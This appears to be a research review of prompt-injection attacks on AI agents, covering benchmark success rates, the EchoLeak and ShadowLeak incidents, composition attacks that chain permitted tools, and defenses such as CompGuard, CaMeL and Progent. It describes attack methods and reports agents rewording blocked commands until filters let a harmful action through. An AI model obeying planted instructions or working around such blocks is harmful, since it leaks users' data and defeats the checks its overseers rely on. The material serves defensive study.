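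Later results were worse than that coding result even though the models were newer, most likely because the attacks improved. Digital Applied (2026) cites Anthropic's June card for a 0.41% success rate for coding attacks on Fable 5, also with 200 attempts per scenario. The September card reports 9.70% for the same model without probes and 2.42% with them. The setups may differ in other ways, but a rate that can rise about sixfold or more in three months depends on the strength of the attacks as much as on the model.

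### Browser agents

A rough comparison for browsers comes from 2025, when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 against an internal attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts per environment. According to OwnYourAI, about 1% of the attacks succeeded, which is a share of attacks, not of environments. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time.

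In the summer of 2026, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, The Decoder reported. That result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% on similar scenarios. For the browser test in the September card, Anthropic generated attacks against the older Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models. Some still succeeded when the additional safeguards were off, so in this setting attackers can reuse at least part of their work from one model on the next.

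Outside researchers have continued to find ways past the defenses of deployed agents. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reported in June that the security company LayerX had bypassed the guardrails of several AI browsers, including Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. Such a demonstration shows that an attack can work, but not how many attempts it took to find it.

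### Attacks collected from competitions

Gray Swan has also made a standard test from its public competitions, using 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models. The attacks are arranged in 37 scenarios covering coding, tool use and computer use, and their goals include stealing private data, destroying files and making unwanted payments. The table gives figures Anthropic published in September for the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

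| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without their probes but with the classifiers that hand cybersecurity and biology requests to an older model, which happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs. These handoffs made no visible difference, since one of 1,653 attacks succeeded against the older model and four of 5,471 succeeded against Fable 5.1 itself.

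Competition attacks work best on the models they were written to attack. To keep the comparison fair, Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets. The test therefore measures how well attacks written for one model work on another. It is better evidence about R, the effort needed to reuse an attack, than about D, the effort needed to develop one.

This may explain why the two tests rank the models differently. Fable 5.1 was far more robust than Opus 5 against the competition attacks, which had a success rate of only 0.3% after 15 attempts when used on Fable 5.1 coding agents. But in the coding test, where the attacker had trained on the same scenarios, Fable 5.1 was more than three times as easy to hijack per attempt as Opus 5. Either result alone would mislead a buyer about which model is safer.

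*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's own October figures for its models. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of attacks typed directly into the conversation and 97.13% of those planted in outside content. If each planted attack independently had a 2.87% chance of success, an attacker making 50 attempts would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once. But a score on a fixed set of tests may not give a real attacker's chance of success per attempt.

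Google's Gemini 4 Carbon appears to be hard to hijack as well. PromptArmor successfully attacked it in *FrontierBreach*, a test built around long office tasks such as analyzing a bond portfolio, and says no other known test includes a successful attack on the model. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has an interest in showing that every model can fail.

### EchoLeak

Success rates from tests don't show what happens when someone studies one product closely. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. An attacker could plant instructions in an email, and Copilot could later send private data to an outside server while answering an ordinary question. Cross notes that the victim did not have to click on anything.

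Microsoft had three safeguards that should have stopped this: a detector for planted instructions, a filter that removed links to outside sites, and a browser rule that limited where a page could load content from. The researchers found a gap in each and built one attack that got past all three. The detector failed because it misjudged a text. The other two were ordinary code and worked as written, but their rules covered too little, much as a coarse CFI list leaves an attacker enough places to jump to. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

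The layers in this case were quite different, so their misses may have been close to independent for a randomly chosen attack. That did not help, because an attacker who can examine the layers one at a time will deliberately search for one of the few texts that pass all of them. Using different kinds of layers makes that search longer, but how much longer depends on whether the attacker can find a way past each layer separately and then combine the results, as Aim's researchers did.

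### Repairs and new routes

In June 2025, the security company Radware told OpenAI that planted instructions could make ChatGPT's research agent leak data from a user's email. By early September, OpenAI had fixed the flaw, which Radware named ShadowLeak, by restricting how the agent could handle web addresses. Later that month, Radware reported a new attack, ZombieAgent, that could leak data without breaking that restriction. OpenAI fixed that flaw in December.

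This is circumvention in the sense used for exploit mitigations, because the new attack no longer needed the blocked step. The same specialists found it, with a head start from their earlier work. The sequence shows that a narrow repair may last only weeks against experts, but not how long ordinary criminals would have needed.

Some repairs also come slowly. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported on 20 August that the assistant Grok was still leaking users' data through a flaw that its developer, xAI, had known about since June. Earlier that week, researchers had shown that a hidden input could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a password. Copilot was thus open to the same kind of theft again 14 months after EchoLeak, though the attack was new and doesn't mean that the EchoLeak repair failed.

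### Real progress or familiar attacks

In August 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). That is still true if "secure" means that no attack works. The dispute is about whether the falling attack success rates mean that attacks have become harder.

The best evidence for real progress comes from comparing different models on the same attacks. On the September version of the Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 6.5% for Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1, which came out three months later. Anthropic found that Opus 5's safety as an agent improved most over Opus 4.8's in resisting injections, across coding, computer use and browsing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test,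 but also that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. The gains hold across several kinds of task, which would be surprising if developers had only taught their models to recognize particular texts.

Comparing the same model on different attacks supports the other reading. When Opus 5 was released, its attack success rate on the Gray Swan test was 2.0% after 15 attempts, and Fable 5's was 2.8%. By September, the test had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the rates were 4.8% and 6.5%. Anthropic had also changed how it ran the test, so the new attacks may not account for the whole rise. But a rise would be expected if models resist familiar attacks better than unfamiliar ones, and Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks can give "a false sense of security".

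Both readings can be right because they concern different kinds of attackers. Attackers who copy last year's methods now fail far more often against the best models, which is useful because most criminals copy. There is much less public evidence that attacks have become harder for those who develop new methods. Shade, which was trained on the scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, still succeeded in 18 of 40 with Fable 5.1's probes switched on.

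## Attacks assembled from actions the agent is allowed to take

Most of the layers around an agent check one thing at a time, such as a text, a tool or an action. In a composition attack, each part looks harmless on its own. For example, an agent may have one tool that can read private data but can't send anything out, and another that can send messages but can't access private data. A check on either tool alone would find nothing wrong, but if the agent passes the first tool's output to the second, the data gets out.

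OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes such attacks in terms of sources and sinks. The attacker needs a way to influence the agent (a source) and an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context (a sink), such as following a link or sending information to a third party.

Shah and Kathrotia, in *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (November 2026), compare these attacks to ROP, which chains code that a program already contains. In their analogy, a malicious tool corresponds to injected code. Scanners that inspect tools before installation keep malicious ones out, much as DEP stops injected code from running, so the attacker uses legitimate tools instead. The agent calls these tools in turn, and they never call one another. Whatever one tool leaves in a file, a setting or the conversation can become input for the next.

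### 360 attacks on coding agents

Shah and Kathrotia tested coding agents on 360 attacks and 200 ordinary tasks. The attacks had goals such as stealing passwords, overwriting a database or weakening encryption settings. Half of the ordinary tasks used the same 32 tools as the attacks, so a defense could not do well simply by banning certain tools.

Without protection, Gemini 3.5 Flash carried out 72.9% of the 354 attacks that ran to completion. The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash carried out 79.4%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 84.5%. Shah and Kathrotia call this increase a scaling law and attribute it to better planning and recovery from errors. Three models from one family are too few to establish a law, but Gemini 3.5 Flash's failures fit the explanation. In six of the eight main categories, it carried out at least 94% of the attacks, but in the category that required the most elaborate technical setup,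 it carried out only 5.7% because it usually got stuck partway. An agent that resists an attack only because it lacks the skill to carry it out will lose that protection as models improve.

Five scanners inspected the 32 tools one by one and flagged none of them. The tools were harmless, so a scanner that flagged one would have been wrong. The result confirms that inspecting single tools can't reveal this kind of attack, but that follows from how the researchers chose the tools. It doesn't measure how well the scanners catch malicious tools.

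The success rates also cover more than agent hijacking. Most of the attacks began with a routine-looking work order, such as a ticket that a developer pastes into the agent. The agent has little reason to distrust this text because it comes with the user's authority. Planted instructions were a separate category of only 30 tasks, and Gemini 3.5 Flash carried out 19 of them (63.3%). With so few tasks, the true rate on similar ones could be anywhere from about 45% to 78%.

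Single agents also refused some openly risky requests. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, refused 15.4% of them. When a planning agent split the work into small jobs for a second agent, direct refusals fell to zero, and 15 of 20 attacks succeeded.

### A defense that checks the combination

Shah and Kathrotia also built a defense, CompGuard, which follows data from one tool to the next. Each tool comes with a declaration of the files, settings and network destinations it needs. CompGuard then works like this:

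1. When the agent calls a tool, CompGuard grants that tool the permissions it declared, and no other tool has any at that moment.
2. While the tool runs, the operating system blocks everything outside those permissions, however the agent worded the command.
3. CompGuard records which values are secret and keeps track of them as tools copy them elsewhere.
4. Before any data leaves the computer, CompGuard checks that the user asked for a report, that the data contains no secrets and that the tool declared the destination.
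5. When the tool finishes, CompGuard shuts it down and withdraws its permissions.

In the example of the two tools, the messaging tool would still work, but CompGuard would stop it from sending the private data.

CompGuard stopped every attack that reached a forbidden action. Under the strict scoring, up to 0.8% of trials still showed traces of an attack, depending on the model. In one trial, a few bytes of a secret reached a test program on the same computer just before CompGuard shut the tool down.

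CompGuard barely disrupted ordinary work. Agents completed 98 of 100 programming tasks with it and 91 without it, because its early blocks stopped them from wandering until they ran out of turns. It raised false alarms in two of those tasks and none in 615 tool calls on a separate set of cloud-computing problems. An earlier version, which treated whole files as secret instead of individual values within them, raised false alarms in 10% of the programming tasks.

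The developers tested CompGuard on attacks they designed themselves, and didn't include an attacker who revised an attack to get around it. Several of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had also started out with attack success rates near zero. CompGuard has an advantage over most of those because an attacker has to find a gap in its rules and can't just persuade a model. Shah and Kathrotia list possible gaps, including file formats that CompGuard can't analyze in detail and encrypted connections that hide their true destination.

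### Chains requested by the agent's own user

Two earlier studies tested attacks composed of allowed actions, with the user as the attacker. They measure whether an agent notices harm spread over several steps, but not whether it can be hijacked.

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) used a program to generate 483 cases in simulated banks, offices and other settings. Each case was a sequence of two to six tool calls in which only the last was harmful, and the program ran each sequence beforehand to confirm that it worked. The agent then received a record of a conversation in which the earlier calls had already been made, and an attacking model had up to three messages to get the agent to make the last one. The attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time on average across eight models, with rates ranging from 77.8% to 95.0%.

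Because the record of earlier steps was invented, the models never had to agree to those steps. On 390 of the cases, a single request for the harmful step succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the whole chain, so composition added about 22 percentage points. The models, which included GPT-4.1, are also old.

The attacker in these simulations knew which tools and data the agent had. Li and colleagues also ran a smaller test on real tool servers, where the attacker knew only which tools existed. On 32 tasks, 35.5% of attacks succeeded with chains prepared in advance, and 12.5% succeeded without them. These results are probably a better guide to what an outsider could do.

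One defense was an instruction to weigh possible harms over the whole conversation before each tool call. On GPT-4.1, it cut the success rate after the attacker's first message from 87.4% to 58.6%, but two more messages raised it back to 86.7%. Attackers who received the exact text of a defense had success rates 7 to 10 percentage points lower than those who didn't. Li and colleagues found that the informed attackers stopped relying on the conversation's ordinary flow and began to argue around the defense, which gave the agent something to refuse.

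*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of drawn-out attack with 644 cases in 28 simulated settings. The success rate for chains of harmless-looking tool calls ranged from 73.3% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 96.3% against Qwen-3. Attempts to talk Claude into the whole harmful task succeeded only 27.2% of the time, so its safety training evidently protected it much better against a harmful request than against a harmful goal split into pieces. A classifier that checked the user's messages lowered the chains' success rate to between 47% and 67%, depending on the model.

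Wording seems to matter for attacks from outside as well. In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried two sets of attacks on unprotected agents. Attacks presented openly succeeded in 12 of 46 runs, and the agents refused in 24. Attacks phrased in routine language succeeded in 23 of 52 runs, and the agents refused in 9. The two sets contained different scenarios, so wording may not account for the whole difference.

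### Whether filters came first

Return-oriented programming spread because data execution prevention had blocked an easier route. Attackers could use composition attacks on agents before anyone had built a filter, because agents are designed to combine tools. Even the simplest hijacking, in which a web page leads an agent to send a user's private data to a stranger, may combine one permitted action that reads the data with another that sends it.

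The November study tested unprotected models, so its success rates show that composition works against such models, but they don't show that filters led attackers to adopt it. The analogy with ROP would hold fully only if attackers were splitting up their attacks because whole ones no longer work.

One demonstration did involve a filter already in use. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code's auto mode to run an attacker's code through steps that each looked harmless, succeeding 60% to 80% of the time in three sets of five trials, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, which drew on a report in The Register. By Rehberger's account, Anthropic replied that the feature was working as designed and relied on a "best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". This shows that a chain of steps can get past a deployed classifier, but Rehberger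 did not compare it with a direct attack on the same system, which might also have worked.

AgentLAB comes closer to such a comparison. Jiang and colleagues planted messages in the content that agents read. They tried a single blunt message, then a series that led gradually to the harmful action. They also tested the series against a detector that scanned tool output.

| Model | Single message | Series of messages | Series, with detector |
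|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The results for GPT-5.1 fit the idea that gradual attacks succeed where direct ones no longer do, but the other models don't form a clear pattern. Claude resisted both attacks, and the gradual attack improved most over the direct one against Llama, which was already easy to hijack directly. Part of the improvement probably came from adaptation rather than composition, because an attacking model revised the gradual attack in response to the agent, while the direct attack was a single message that followed a fixed template. The detector stopped most of the gradual attacks, although attackers who wrote their texts to evade it might have done better.

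There is some evidence that real attackers have changed their methods, but toward persuasion. OpenAI observed that as models became less likely to obey blunt commands in web pages, attackers began to borrow from social engineering, the tricks con artists use on people. The company added that detectors usually miss the most developed of these attacks, because recognizing them is as hard as recognizing a lie. It gave no counts, so the size of the shift is unknown. Still, the defense improved first and the attacks changed afterwards, as the ROP analogy requires.

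### How to measure a shift toward composition

If composition attacks made up a growing share of successful attacks, that alone would not show that filters had caused attackers to switch to them. Suppose 40 direct attacks and 10 composition attacks succeed against an agent without a filter. A filter then cuts the successful direct attacks to 5 and leaves the composition attacks at 10. The share of composition attacks rises from 20% to 67%, although no attacker has changed method.

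The number of composition attacks has to rise as well. If it went from 10 to 24 while direct attacks fell from 40 to 5, then 14 of the 35 attacks that the filter had stopped, or 40%, would have come back in another form. In general,

share of stopped attacks that return = rise in composition attacks / fall in direct attacks

Researchers could measure this by randomly assigning attackers to an agent with or without a filter, giving them all the same goals and time, and letting them choose their own methods. They should also record how long each successful attack took to develop. If 40% of the stopped attacks return but take five times as long to develop, the filter has still raised D, the effort needed for a first working attack.

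No published experiment of this kind seems to exist, but Zhang and colleagues report a relevant observation from tests of OpenClaw, an agent platform. After the agent's ability to run commands was restricted, the number of attack chains that did their damage through a reading tool rose from 3 to 8. The study doesn't count how many command-based attacks the restriction stopped, so this increase can't be turned into a rate. The researchers warn against reading it as one and call for tests that track the same harmful effects before and after a restriction.

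Blocking an action can also lead the agent itself to try another way. Zhang and colleagues built AGATE, a defense that uses ordinary code to check who authorized an action and where its data came from. In one trial with a simulated mailbox, AGATE blocked an action because part of the request matched text from an untrusted source. The agent then rewrote the request, and a later call to permanently delete mail went through.

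Shah and Kathrotia saw the same behavior when they replaced CompGuard's full protection with a filter that searched commands for forbidden patterns. In one category of attack, the model reworded commands after the filter rejected them, and 19 of 30 attacks succeeded, compared with 17 without the filter. They conclude that the filter's error messages helped the model get around it, but a difference of two attacks could easily be chance. The filter cut the success rate from 97.1% to 3.1% in another category, and from 79.6% to 66.9% on average across all eight categories.

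With exploit mitigations, attackers had to find their own way around a block. An agent that learns why its action failed and is still trying to finish the task may find a way around the block for the attacker. Defenses that return detailed error messages may therefore add less to D than their block rate suggests.

### Tools that developers can take away

The supply of fragments also differs. Attackers who reuse code have a large, mostly fixed stock of them, which defenders can't remove without rebuilding the code that programs depend on.

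An agent usually has far fewer tools than a program has fragments of code, but each tool does much more. A single call can send an email or delete a folder. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, examined the tools on 1,360 public servers that used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of the 12,230 tools, 1,062 (8.7%) could have served in an attack that brings in outside text, collects private data and sends it away, and 27.2% of the servers had at least one such tool.

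The census is more than a year old, and it measures what users could install. An attack works only if one agent has tools for every step. Zhao and colleagues say the protocol made this too easy because it had no way to limit an agent to the tools a task requires.

Developers can impose such limits themselves by removing tools that a task doesn't require. A program needs its libraries every time it runs, but an agent that summarizes a web page doesn't need an email tool, and planted text can't make it use a tool it doesn't have. Tight limits need not make an agent less useful. In Shah and Kathrotia's cloud-computing tests, agents that could only read diagnostic information identified the cause of a fault in 85 of 100 cases, compared with 82 for unrestricted agents.

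Removing one of two actions that are dangerous together doesn't help when a task requires both. An agent that has to email a summary of a confidential report must be able to read the report and send email. A defense then has to distinguish legitimate messages from data theft, and the two can look much alike. AGATE blocked actions in 6 of 11 harmless file-handling scenarios, mostly because the agent was copying text as part of its job.

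Giving an agent a command line undoes most of the benefit of removing its other tools. A coding agent can use the command line to read files, connect to the internet and write new programs, even if its developer has removed the separate tools for doing so. A check on tool calls may then detect only that the agent started a program, and miss what the program does. As with ROP, there are too many actions an attacker could combine to list them all. The developer of such an agent has to limit what the operating system lets any of the agent's programs do, as CompGuard does.

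## Limits enforced outside the model

A developer can assume that planted text will sometimes hijack a model, and use ordinary code to limit what the model's output can lead to, instead of trying to make the model more resistant. The code applies the same rule whether or not the model has been hijacked. CompGuard, the defense against composition attacks, works this way. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* describes how research since 2024 has converged on such defenses. The best known is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025.

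### One email task, step by step

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with a harmless example in which a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in their last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, extracts an address from it and sends the reminder there.
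2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels the text with its source and with who may read it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with the email's labels, because the address came from the email. The planning model never sees it.
5. Before the interpreter sends the reminder, it checks the recipient and the labels against a policy. If Bob is a trusted contact, the reminder goes out. If the address is unknown, the interpreter can ask the user.

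The policies are Python functions that the interpreter runs at each tool call, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026).

Suppose the email also contains planted instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The program has no step that forwards the inbox, and the model that reads the email can't add one. That model can at most return the stranger's address instead of Bob's, and the check in step 5 catches an unknown address. The two-model design Willison proposed in 2023 had no labels, and CaMeL's developers pointed out that it would have missed this substitution. Even with labels, an attacker might redirect the reminder to another trusted contact.

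### What the labels cost

CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. Later tests by other researchers, including the AutoDojo tests, support that claim for security but show a large loss of usefulness.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the policy checks on and off, which shows where the loss comes from. They ran each of the 16 tasks three times. The attack counts cover only completed runs.

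| Model | Policy checks | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Writing the plan in advance alone stopped about 99% of the attacks. The policy checks stopped the rest, but they also prevented almost half of the work the agent could otherwise do. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks. Both models fell to the same score, and better planning would not recover most of the loss, because the policies forbid steps that some tasks require.

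Two of the five successful attacks bypassed the plan. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents could select any of them. Script interpreters in browsers create a similar weakness.

### Gaps in the tracking

A label protects data only as long as the software keeps track of the label. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes lost labels. For example, putting an untrusted value inside a longer piece of text could make the interpreter treat it as trusted. They built their own agent, Randori, on an interpreter with machine-checked proofs that rule out this kind of error.

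Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One coordinated the work, one read a database of job applicants and one sent messages. The database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent correctly treated the database text as untrusted, but included a summary of it in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

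CaMeL protected each agent but not the connection between agents, a gap like the one between C and Rust code in the same program. The researchers' fix sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and never with the fix. The fix reduced task completion, but less for stronger models.

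### Permissions that change during a task

CaMeL struggles when the steps of a task are in the untrusted text itself, because its planning model can't read them. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. Progent instead keeps a list of permitted tool calls and can update it during the task.

At first, the agent may only search for that email. One task on the list is to post a summary of recent emails on Slack, a workplace chat service, so a language model drafts a new policy that also lets the agent read the inbox and post to Slack. Code compares the old and new policies. If the new one permits any call that the old one did not, someone has to approve it. Once the agent has the user's Slack name, the policy can be narrowed to that recipient automatically. If a planted instruction then leads the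 model to add permission to send email, that change also needs approval, and the approver can refuse it.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) reports that Progent cut attack success from 41.2% to 2.2%. The current version of the Progent paper gives a fall from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, with little loss of usefulness. In that test, the system automatically approved every expansion of the policy, so the 1.0% depends heavily on the judgment of the model that wrote the policies. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so reviewing them would interrupt users fairly rarely.

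### Design patterns and the Rule of Two

Developers can also build restrictions into an agent's basic design. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this, all meant to make it impossible for untrusted text to trigger a harmful action once the agent has read it.

| Pattern | Restriction | What planted text can still do |
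|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees the results | Nothing through those results |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the content of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer for that document |
| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted text only by reference | Falsify an extracted value |
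| Code then execute | The planning model writes a complete program in advance, as in CaMeL | Falsify a value the program uses |
| Context minimization | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the chosen action, if the user pasted in the planted text |

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is easier to apply. It lists three abilities: reading untrusted text, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. An agent should have at most two of these in one session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. For example, an email assistant that reads messages from strangers and can access the whole inbox should send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked them.

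The rule targets the worst outcomes, such as theft of private data. Meta acknowledges that a user may approve a warning without reading it and that the rule doesn't prevent spam or misinformation in the agent's answers.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, examined a similar restriction with machine-checked proofs. Under this restriction, once an agent reads any untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool that an attacker could misuse through planted text. The attacker then can't make the agent leak anything that the task itself would not reveal. The proof assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single tool call and that the attacker can't observe timing. It covers leaks but not other harmful actions.

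Meta allows an agent to browse the web and then access private data, provided that its communication is cut off before the second step. Dongol shows that this cutoff can come too late to protect private data already in the agent's memory. Meta's sequence is therefore safe only if the session starts without such data.

An agent that has to answer an email after reading it can't give up its email tool, but the user can be asked to approve the reply. In Dongol's example, if Alice approves the next use of the email tool, a planted instruction can make the agent use that approval to send out her private data first. Approving the exact message instead means the attacker can get only what she meant to send.

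*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system that uses exact approvals and keeps private data out of the model's input by replacing it with reference numbers and short summaries. In the paper's tests, 0.64% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against the protected agent, compared with 31.48% against an unprotected one. The protected agent completed 59 of 97 harmless tasks, and the unprotected agent completed 68.

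### Restrictions in released agents

Developers have mostly released simpler restrictions. Microsoft, for example, blocks known ways of sending data out. OpenAI advises users to turn on only the connectors (links to other services) that a task needs, which leaves the choice to the user. Google's Gemini disables some tools under certain conditions, but Christodorescu and colleagues report that a determined attacker can get around this restriction with several layers of instructions.

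OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent released in November 2025, can run its tool calls in containers that restrict access to the rest of the computer. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* notes that users have to turn this on, and that OpenClaw's own documentation calls it "not a perfect security boundary". Most programs on Windows XP likewise had to opt in to DEP.

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues tested OpenClaw and three similar agents and found that several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. In all four agents, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed input. An operating system normally separates the two, so that an attacker who takes over one program can't also switch off the checks on it. The researchers concluded that established operating-system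 techniques could fix many of the flaws, though some features would remain insecure by design.

### Vague requests

Christodorescu and colleagues raise four difficulties with these limits. One is that the user's request rarely contains a policy. Suppose a user asks a browser agent to post a comment on a numbered issue in a software project, saying that the work is done. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else on the site. The user doesn't state those restrictions, so someone or something has to infer them.

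If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, but it has already read untrusted text. Erasing that text before setting the new policy is safe but may remove information the agent needs.

Progent lets a model guess the policy and requires approval to widen it. Organizations can also set permanent rules that no policy for a single task can override. These measures limit the damage from a bad guess but can't prevent one. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly criticizes handwritten policies because Progent's guarantees depend on people writing them correctly and completely.

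Dongol's standard doesn't need a separate policy on what the agent may disclose. It compares the agent with a copy that carries out the same plan but never obeys untrusted text, and it counts information as leaked only if the copy would not reveal it. But the standard takes the plan as given, so it can't detect that a model misunderstood the request.

### Clicks with little meaning

A rule about sending email is easy to write because the tool call names the recipient. Rules are harder to write for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because it only clicks at certain positions. The same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious page, depending on what is on the screen.

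A system called ceLLMate inspects the web requests that result from an agent's clicks, which are more meaningful than the clicks themselves, but it doesn't cover desktop programs. Another approach is to plan for many possible screens in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL so that its planning model writes a program with branches for events such as a cookie notice. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a test of ordinary computer tasks.

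An attacker could still put a fake cookie notice on a page and lead the agent to a malicious site, because the agent's plan included closing a cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues conclude that any defense these agents have against such deception will be probabilistic.

### Labels that spread

When a model reads several texts, nobody can determine which of them influenced a particular word of its answer, so the software has to give the answer the labels of every text. After a few steps, everything may be labeled both private and untrusted, and the policy then blocks most actions.

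Separate conversations slow this spread because each answer inherits labels only from the texts in its own conversation. FIDES, another label-tracking system, also hides selected information from the model, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports only a modest loss in usefulness.

Randori adds exceptions. Before the agent reads any untrusted data, the planning model can mark data that the program should later treat as trusted. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 harmless banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. With a model other than GPT-5.2, removing these exceptions lowered completed runs from 36 to 30.

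### Permitted data that misleads

In both successful attacks on Randori, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent did what the user asked, using data it had permission to use.

This is the hardest of the four objections to answer, because data has to influence an agent that acts on it. Removing every instruction from a web page would not protect the agent from false facts on the page. Shi and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that trick an agent into choosing the attacker's product from several valid options. Developers can limit the damage, for example by requiring approval for payments to new recipients, but label checks can't determine whether an invoice is genuine.

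### CFI or a memory-safe language

A plan fixed in advance closely resembles control-flow integrity (CFI). Peters-Gill and colleagues apply the term to agents, where it means that tool calls must follow a plan based only on trusted information. CaMeL's plans can be much stricter than the lists of allowed jumps that CFI uses for ordinary programs, because each plan covers one request rather than everything a program might do. But they share CFI's main weakness, because an attacker can change the data a plan uses without changing the plan.

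Labels are more like a memory-safe language, because they are meant to rule out a whole class of failures without recognizing individual attacks. But a memory-safe language enforces a rule that its designers can define once for every program, such as never writing past the end of a buffer. No such rule determines whether an agent should send a particular email, because the same email may be what one user wants and a theft of another user's data.

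How closely an agent's limits resemble either defense therefore depends on who writes the policy. If a rule holds for every task, such as never sending passwords outside the company, the company's developers can write it once and enforce it everywhere. This kind of rule most closely resembles a memory-safe language, if the software tracks passwords correctly.

If a model writes the policy from each request, the result is more like CFI with an imperfect list of allowed destinations. A list that is too permissive may allow attacks, and one that is too strict blocks legitimate work. The policy may be wrong, but if the model writes it before reading untrusted text, an attacker can't influence it by rewording that text. An injection detector lacks this protection because it has to evaluate the attacker's text.

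If users approve the exceptions, security depends on their attention. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that people get tired of approval requests, and Claude Code's users approved 93% of the requests they received. Even if code enforces a rule perfectly, an attack can succeed when the user approves it out of habit.

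## Which evidence would tell lasting cost from circumvention

Software makers adopted DEP, canaries and ASLR because they added little overhead and worked with most existing programs, even though each stopped only some attacks. Agent developers have made similar choices. They can add a detector without redesigning the agent, and the restrictions they have released are mostly simpler than CaMeL, which blocks much of an agent's ordinary work.

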